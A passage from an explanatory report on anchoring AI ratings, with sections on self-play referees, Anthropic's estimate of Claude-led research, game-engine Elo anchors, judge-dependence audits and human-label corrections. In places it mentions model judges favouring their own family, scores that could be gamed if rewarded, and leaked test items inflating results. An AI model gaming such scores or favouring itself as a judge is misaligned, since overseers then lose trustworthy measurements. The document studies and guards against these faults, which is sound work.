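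Kwok and colleagues convert the wins into Elo-style ratings that start at 1,500. On a fixed set of 64 tasks, which each model attempted twice, the ratings put 17 models in the same order as their grounded accuracy, from GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,588 to Qwen3-30B at 1,005. The two orders were almost bound to match, because every model faced the same tasks and a win is by definition a grounded answer, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the ratings work. The method is useful because no model judges who wins.

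The researchers also used the ratings for self-play, in which a generator chooses faults that target the solver's current weaknesses and the solver trains on those faults. Over six rounds, the solver's rating rose by 228 points.

| Round | Solver's rating | Correct answers | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,438 | 89.6% | 51% |
| 2 | 1,790 | 97.2% | 19% |
| 3 | 1,514 | 98.6% | 48% |
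| 6 | 1,666 | 99.3% | 33% |

Most of that gain did not carry over to the fixed tasks. Qwen3-30B, the model the researchers trained, gave 2 grounded answers in 128 attempts before self-play and 4 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. Those two results are only about 16 points apart on the rating scale for the fixed tasks. A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, went from 65 grounded answers to 67 after the same kind of training.

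The referee was equally strict in both settings, but the fixed tasks were much harder for Qwen3-30B. Before training, it found the right cause for 89.6% of the self-play tasks and 3.9% of the fixed ones. It therefore had much to gain in self-play from learning to inspect more evidence, but on the fixed tasks it seldom found the answer. The self-play rating was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 161 points across three training runs in the last round.

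Another experiment gives better evidence that training with this referee can help. Kwok and colleagues trained the same model to seek evidence and tested it before and after training on the same batch of about 500 held-out attempts. Correct answers rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and grounded ones from 24.4% to 34.7%.

The referee can also make mistakes because it accepts only one path of evidence for each fault. An agent that finds the cause by another valid route may lose. In 7 of the 64 fixed tasks, even an agent that follows a single shortest route from the symptom to the cause can fail the evidence test.

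### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed measuring how much of a company's research AI systems lead, so that the public can follow how far AI is building its own successors. No program can check this share, so Anthropic used its own models to estimate it. The estimated share of Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

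IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic used Claude to grade AI's part in its work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work. A separate Claude model then graded the AI's part on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

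"Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The grader placed no work at the top level, but more than 90% at collaboration or above.

The 26% therefore depends heavily on how the grader distinguishes collaborating from leading. If it wrongly classified one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude and made no other errors, a reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%. The opposite error would make the reported share too low. Using a separate copy of the model as the grader, without access to the first model's conversation, helped in the essay experiment, but it would not remove a bias that all Claude models share.

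The growth since February is harder to explain as a grading error. A grader that wrongly promoted one in ten collaborative tasks would have reported more than 1% in February too, unless collaborative tasks were then less than a tenth of the total. This reasoning holds only if the same grader applied the same standard to both months. Even then, the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that matter most for progress.

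Unlike the scores in the earlier examples, this one is not used to choose Claude's next answer or train its next version. Its errors would mislead readers, but the system does not select for them. It could start to do so if Anthropic rewarded teams or models for raising the score.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining a related question, whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

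According to a summary by Globaia, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This fits the grader's finding that no work was fully autonomous. But METR's finding does not test the 26% figure, because the number of tasks a model leads, many of which may be routine, does not determine whether it doubles the pace of research.

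METR's evidence is also hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

An outside review does not always lower a company's estimate of its AI's capabilities. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

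Surveying Anthropic's staff would not necessarily give a better answer either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models and judged it weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. A better test would have people rate a random sample of specific tasks without seeing Claude's verdicts, then compare their ratings with Claude's. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, which should be enough for this test.

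## Choosing and maintaining a fixed anchor

The right anchor depends on which fault a developer wants to detect, and no anchor measures everything. Human ratings could reveal a bias common to all Claude models, but they would not have helped detect the Leela Zero networks that were promoted by luck. Detecting those took new games against an unchanged opponent.

| Anchor | Faults it can detect | What it leaves unmeasured |
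|---|---|---|
| Frozen outside opponent | Accumulated luck, stretched scale | Strength against other styles, weaknesses the opponent shares |
| Varied frozen pool | Cycles, lost skills | Weaknesses common to the whole pool |
| Exact solution | Stretched scale near perfect play, mistakes shared by a whole lineage | Differences between weak players, tasks nobody has solved |
| Human opponents | Wrong level relative to people | Gaps above the best people |
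| Human labels | Judge's leniency, self-preference, family preference | Labellers' own errors and tastes |
| Judges from unrelated lineages | Self-preference, family preference | Errors and tastes the judges share |
| Active search for weaknesses | Severe weaknesses hidden by a good average | Average strength, weaknesses the search misses |

One anchor can miss what another catches. ELF exposed Leela Zero's drift but shares KataGo's ring weakness.

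### A perfect opponent in Connect Four

A perfect player might make an ideal anchor because it never changes and shares none of the rated agents' mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents with networks of many sizes to play Connect Four and rated 1,326 of them against one another. They then calculated a second set of ratings using only games against a perfect solver.

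The solver was very informative about the strongest agents. The internal ratings rose steadily with network size and then levelled off, which could have meant that training had stalled. Games against the solver showed that the largest agents were within 10 points of perfect play and had almost no room to improve.

The same anchor was unreliable for agents far from perfect play. The lowest finite rating was almost 1,200 points below the solver's, which corresponds to about one win in 1,000 games. Several agents never won and received a rating of minus infinity. The first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so an agent can score against a perfect opponent only when it moves first and avoids serious mistakes. Poor and terrible agents both almost always fail to do this, so their results against the solver do little to distinguish them.

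An agent that wins one of 1,000 games against the solver and loses the rest could be anywhere from about 900 to 1,840 points below it. If the two players were equally strong, 1,000 games would be enough to measure the gap to within about 22 points.

Neumann and Gros solved this by weakening the solver. The solver gives every legal move a value, so they had it choose moves at random, with better moves more likely. They varied one setting, which controlled how much more likely the better moves were, to produce opponents ranging from almost perfect to almost random. They rated the agents using only games that involved at least one of these opponents.

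On this new scale, ratings rose by about 350 points for a tenfold increase in network size, almost the same rate as on the internal scale. The internal scale was therefore not noticeably stretched, unlike Leela Zero's. However, an opponent that errs at random may not make the mistakes that a person or another program would, so the check does not cover every style of play.

Exact solutions are available only for fairly small games, and even those can require substantial computing resources. For Pentago, a game with far more possible moves per turn, the researchers used a 4-terabyte database of optimal moves for the first half of each game and their own best agent, with ten times the usual search, for the rest. The combined opponent was very strong but only partly independent of the researchers' own agents.

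They also found that a network's errors on positions labelled by a solver were a poor guide to how playing strength grew. A set of correct answers is a sound anchor for measuring how well a system gives those answers, but playing a whole game well may be a different skill.

### Frozen pools and extra copies

A varied pool of opponents can reveal skills that a system has lost. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained simulated badminton players against earlier versions of themselves, then tested each new version against 30 frozen ones saved at regular intervals. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some did well against recent opponents and worse against an older style, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

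Each pairing had 200 rallies, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The average win rate across all 30 opponents is much more precise, with a margin of about 1.3 points. With 30 pairings, one or two will probably stand out by chance.

Frozen opponents can also put separately trained systems on one rating scale. Ding compared a group trained against mostly recent opponents with one that switched to a wider range of older opponents halfway through. Both groups played the same frozen versions. The first group stopped improving at about 3 million training steps, and the second continued improving until 5 or 6 million. Like SAI's panel, though, the pool of frozen versions could not reveal a weakness that all its members shared.

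A pool's ratings also depend on who is in it. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. All three then have equal ratings. Now someone adds an exact copy of C, and every pair plays equally often. With C's rating fixed at zero, the new ratings are:

| Player | Original pool | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −35 |
| B | 0 | +35 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

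B now leads A by 70 points, although no player has changed and A still beats B 70% of the time. Fixing C's rating cannot prevent this, because it happens when A plays its hardest opponent twice as often and B plays its easiest opponent twice as often.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the ratings of unchanged programs can shift when the pool changes. It avoids this problem by calculating each program's Elo score only from its win rate against one baseline, which has a fixed rating of 1,000. An 89% win rate in 9×9 Go gives a rating of 1,363, regardless of which other programs are in the pool.

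That solution brings back the limits of a single opponent. In separate tests, the same training method produced a program that won 81% of its games against the Go engine Pachi, a lead of 252 rating points. The program also won all 100 games against the older engine GnuGo, and a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite lead. A developer can keep a varied pool without this sensitivity by freezing the pool's membership and counting each group of close relatives as one opponent.

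### One chess model with two ratings

A system's rating can depend on which outside opponents it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to choose moves without searching ahead, using Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games. The largest model earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people and 2,299 against bots on the website Lichess.

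The two ratings differ by 596 points. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,895 should score about 97% against one rated 2,299, so the ratings cannot both describe the model's strength on the same scale.

The researchers suggest three possible reasons:

- People tend to resign when they are losing badly, but bots play on. The model sometimes wanders between several winning plans and lets a won game slip into a draw or a loss.
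- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have different zero points.
- The model makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than people do.

The researchers did not test which reason matters most. They could have learned more by having Stockfish play people at a setting already rated against bots. If a different zero point explains the gap, Stockfish's rating should rise by a similar amount. They did try to reduce the first problem by having the program play Stockfish's preferred move whenever the model's five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, so the rating is for the model with some help from Stockfish.

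Ruoss and colleagues also entered their own models in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. They anchored the tournament ratings by giving their largest model the rating it had earned against bots, so that model's two ratings match by design.

| Player | Tournament | Lichess, against bots |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest new model | 2,025 | 2,054 |
| Largest new model | 2,299 | 2,299 |
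| Leela, move-choosing network without search | 2,292 | 2,224 |
| Leela, with search | 2,858 | 2,620 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,711 | 2,713 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 | 2,940 |

The two sets of opponents give similar results for Stockfish but not for Leela. Adding search raised Leela's rating by 566 points in the tournament and by 396 on Lichess. A conversion between two scales that works for one engine may therefore fail for another.

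The researchers limit their claim of grandmaster strength to games against people. People are the right anchor for that claim, but the result does not predict how the model would do against engines.

### A human ladder for Generals.io

Even with one set of human opponents, the evidence for a ranking can depend on how the rating system works. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players cannot see most of the map, then entered it in the game's public one-on-one ladder for two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

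Those standings are weaker evidence than they look. The website displays its estimate of a player's skill minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate. Playing more games reduces the uncertainty, so the displayed rating can rise even if the skill estimate stays the same. The ten standings also follow one continuous record, so they are not ten independent tests.

Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from the period and recalculated everyone's rating. They tried several values of K, the multiplier that sets how far each game moves an Elo rating. By the paper's rule of thumb, a rating reflects about the last 400/K games, so a larger K makes it respond faster to recent results.

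| K | Recent games reflected | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is rated as high, all players | Same, players with at least 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The agent came first at every setting, and its lead hardly changed, but confidence in that result fell as K rose. For a player who always faces equal opponents, luck alone gives the rating a standard deviation of about 30 points when K is 10 and about 59 when K is 40. With 14,616 players on the ladder, a few lucky runs can produce very high ratings.

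The researchers also used three settings of OpenSkill, the website's rating system. Under five of their six settings, they report more than 95% confidence that the agent was the strongest of the 571 players with at least 100 games. If all players were included, confidence under the Elo setting with K at 20 would also not exceed 95%.

The results of direct matches do not depend on K. The agent beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, a lead of 180 rating points. It beat the other top-rated person by 32 to 18, a lead of 100. These results are better evidence that the agent is superhuman than any choice of rating constant could be. They leave open whether someone could find a weakness by studying its play systematically, as researchers did with KataGo.

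### Auditing whether judges are independent

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to test for this directly. The test looks at how two models fail, because their correct answers will agree even when the models are independent.

The audit needs questions with known answers and results from many models. For each pair of models, it has three steps:

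1. Measure each question's difficulty, d, as the share of the other models that got it wrong.
2. Estimate how often each of the two models fails at that level of difficulty. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of the two rates, p₁ × p₂.
3. Compare this with what happened, giving more weight to easy questions.

The result is an index of shared failure:

index = average of (1 − d) × (F − p₁ × p₂)

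F is 1 if both models failed the question and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models each fail 10% of 200 easy questions, where d is 0.125. They should both fail about 2 of them by chance. If they both fail 12, the excess is 10 in 200, or 0.05, and the weighted index is 0.044. Now suppose they each fail 80% of 200 hard questions, where d is 0.8. They should both fail about 128 by chance. If they both fail 138, the excess is again 0.05, but the weighted index is only 0.010.

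To judge whether an index could be due to luck, the researchers simulate many sets of results in which the two models fail independently. They also adjust for the number of pairs tested, which was 153 with their 18 models.

When both models choose a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, a second index measures whether they choose the same one more often than the other models' choices would predict. If nine wrong options are equally tempting, two independent models will match 11% of the time, so a match is informative. If one option attracts 80% of wrong answers, they will match about 64% of the time, so a match is much less informative.

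Kuai and colleagues calculated both indices from 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They found significant dependence between models in the same family, especially Llama, and between models from different companies. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that shared errors. The audit cannot establish whether the cause was shared data, similar training or something else.

These indices correlated with how much a judge overrated each model, at 0.51 and 0.52 on 1,000 law and business questions and at 0.44 and 0.46 on a mathematics test. A simple count of how often two models gave the same wrong answer had no significant relationship with the judges' errors, so the adjustments for difficulty and tempting options seem to matter.

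One weakness in the evidence is its measure of overrating, which compares the share of accepted answers that are right. That share is lower for weaker models even when the judge treats all models equally. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 97% of accepted answers are right for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 83% for one with 60% accuracy. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences in the models' accuracy.

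The other weakness is that the results are sensitive to the weighting. Without extra weight on easy questions, the first index's correlation on the mathematics test drops from 0.44 to 0.03. Squaring the weight instead lowers the correlation to 0.28, which is no longer statistically significant. Testing the original weighting on new models and questions would show whether it works more generally.

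The researchers also used the audit to combine three judges, giving less weight to judges that shared errors with one another or with the model under test. This raised accuracy to 88.2%, from 84.7% with a simple majority vote. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the audit added only 0.1 percentage points. For now, the audit is mainly useful for showing which judges should not count as separate evidence.

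### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's average error even when its cause is unknown. Suppose a judge compares a model with a baseline on 5,000 prompts and gives the model 60% of the wins. On another 400 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, the judge and human raters each choose a winner. The judge gives the model 61% of the wins, and the raters give it 54%.

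The judge is 7 points too generous on the labelled prompts, so the corrected estimate is:

60% + (54% − 61%) = 53%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use a version called prediction-powered inference. The correction lowers the model's lead over the baseline from 70 Elo points to 21.

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the labelled prompts, or 40 of 400. The judge must then have favoured the model on 34 of these and the baseline on 6, which accounts for the difference of 28 wins. The standard error has one part for each set of prompts:

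standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 5,000 + (0.10 − 0.07²) / 400) = 1.7 percentage points

The 95% margin is about 3.3 points. Using the 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 54% with a margin of 4.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts gives about the same precision as 870 human labels alone.

If the disagreement rate is 25%, the margin grows to about 5.0 points and the gain vanishes. The break-even rate in this example is about 23%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval disagreed with experts 34% of the time, which would be too often for this simple correction to help.

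A less accurate judge can still be used with a partial correction, which gives its verdicts less weight. With 25% disagreement, halving the usual weight gives an estimate of 53.5% with a margin of 4.3 points. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts are related, which can be estimated from the labelled prompts.

The correction changes the conclusion as well as the score. Without it, the judge's 60% has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so the model looks clearly better than the baseline. The corrected range is 49.7% to 56.3%, which just includes 50%, an even result.

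The labelled prompts must be a random sample, because a judge may make more errors on difficult prompts. Each model also needs its own labels, because some of the 7 points may come from the judge's bias toward its own model family. Subtracting the same amount from an unrelated competitor would then underrate it.

Finally, the estimate can only be as good as the labels. If people choose the wrong winner at random 10% of the time, a model that deserves a 70% win rate will receive 66%. If they consistently prefer confident but inaccurate answers, the correction will shift the score to reflect that preference.

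### Keeping an anchor useful

Ratings measured against an anchor become less precise as systems move further from it in strength. The table shows the number of games needed to measure a lead to within 20 points with 95% confidence, assuming no draws.

| True lead over the anchor | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,200 |
| 200 | 76% | 1,600 |
| 400 | 91% | 3,500 |
| 800 | 99% | 30,000 |
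| 1,200 | 99.9% | 290,000 |

A project should add a stronger opponent before its programs score much above 90% against the existing one. Question sets likewise need harder questions before most models answer nearly everything correctly, because after that a few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key can determine how the models rank.

Leaked test items cause a different problem, because a model can score well by remembering answers. If evaluators know how many items leaked, they can calculate the most that memorization could have inflated the score. Ruoss and colleagues found that 1.33% of their chess puzzles started from positions in the training data. Even if their largest model solved all of those from memory, its accuracy on the rest would be 95.3%, compared with 95.4% overall.

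The set of ordinary test positions had a much larger overlap, 14.7%, mostly from common openings. A model that knew all the overlapping positions and got 60% of the others right would score almost 66%. Exact matches are also easier to find than reworded questions. Keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly reduces the risk but makes comparisons over time harder.

A judge model can become unavailable. Kuai and colleagues began with 18 models, but only 14 were still available when they ran the mathematics test. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight judge, although newer judges may eventually grade much better.

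A developer may also update a judge without changing its name. To detect this, a benchmark's maintainers can keep a fixed set of answers and have the judge regrade it before every test. Suppose an unchanged judge reverses 5% of its verdicts each time, equally often in both directions. On 500 answers, the net change in the win rate would have a standard deviation of 1 point, so a shift of 3 points would be strong evidence that something had changed.

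When an anchor needs replacing, the old and new ones should overlap, which for game programs means playing both against several programs of intermediate strength. Each replacement adds error. With 1,000 games between near-equal players for each replacement, the standard error after four replacements is about 22 points. Testers can then check the overall rating level with new games against people, like those used for the Swedish chess list.

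For judges, the overlap should include models from different families. These scores are invented:

| | Old judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| Model B | 58% | 66% | +8 |

If the benchmark's maintainers regraded only model A, they might subtract 3 points from every new score, which would leave model B 5 points higher than under the old judge. No single adjustment works for both models. The new judge may favour B, the old one may have favoured A, or the new one may be more accurate. Human labels on the same answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

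Which checks a project runs often depends on time and money. Games against frozen programs take little time, but Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest model against people because of the time involved. Labelling 400 answers for each of 20 models takes 8,000 human verdicts. At more than an hour each, as in GDPval, that is over 8,000 hours of expert work. A small pilot can show whether the judge agrees with people often enough for the correction to save labels. If it does not, the money is better spent on human grading for the few models whose order matters most.

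### What to report with a rating

A published rating should come with at least the following information:

- The exact version of every opponent, judge and baseline, with test dates and any known relationship to the system under test.
- The fixed reference, its value and the evidence for that value.
- The rating formula and its constants, including whether the ratings come from one joint fit or a running total.
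- The number of games or verdicts, the wins, draws and losses in each pairing, and the margin of error.
- The thinking time, hardware and openings for games, or the prompt, answer order and grading criteria for judges.
- The number of versions or variants tested before choosing the one reported.
- The internal gain beside the gain against at least one outside reference.
- For model judges, the number of human labels, how the researchers chose them, the disagreement rate for each tested model, and the scores before and after correction.
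- Any known overlap between test items and training data.
- Any change of anchor, with results from the period when both were in use.
- Any search for weaknesses, with its computing budget and results, or a statement that nobody has carried one out.
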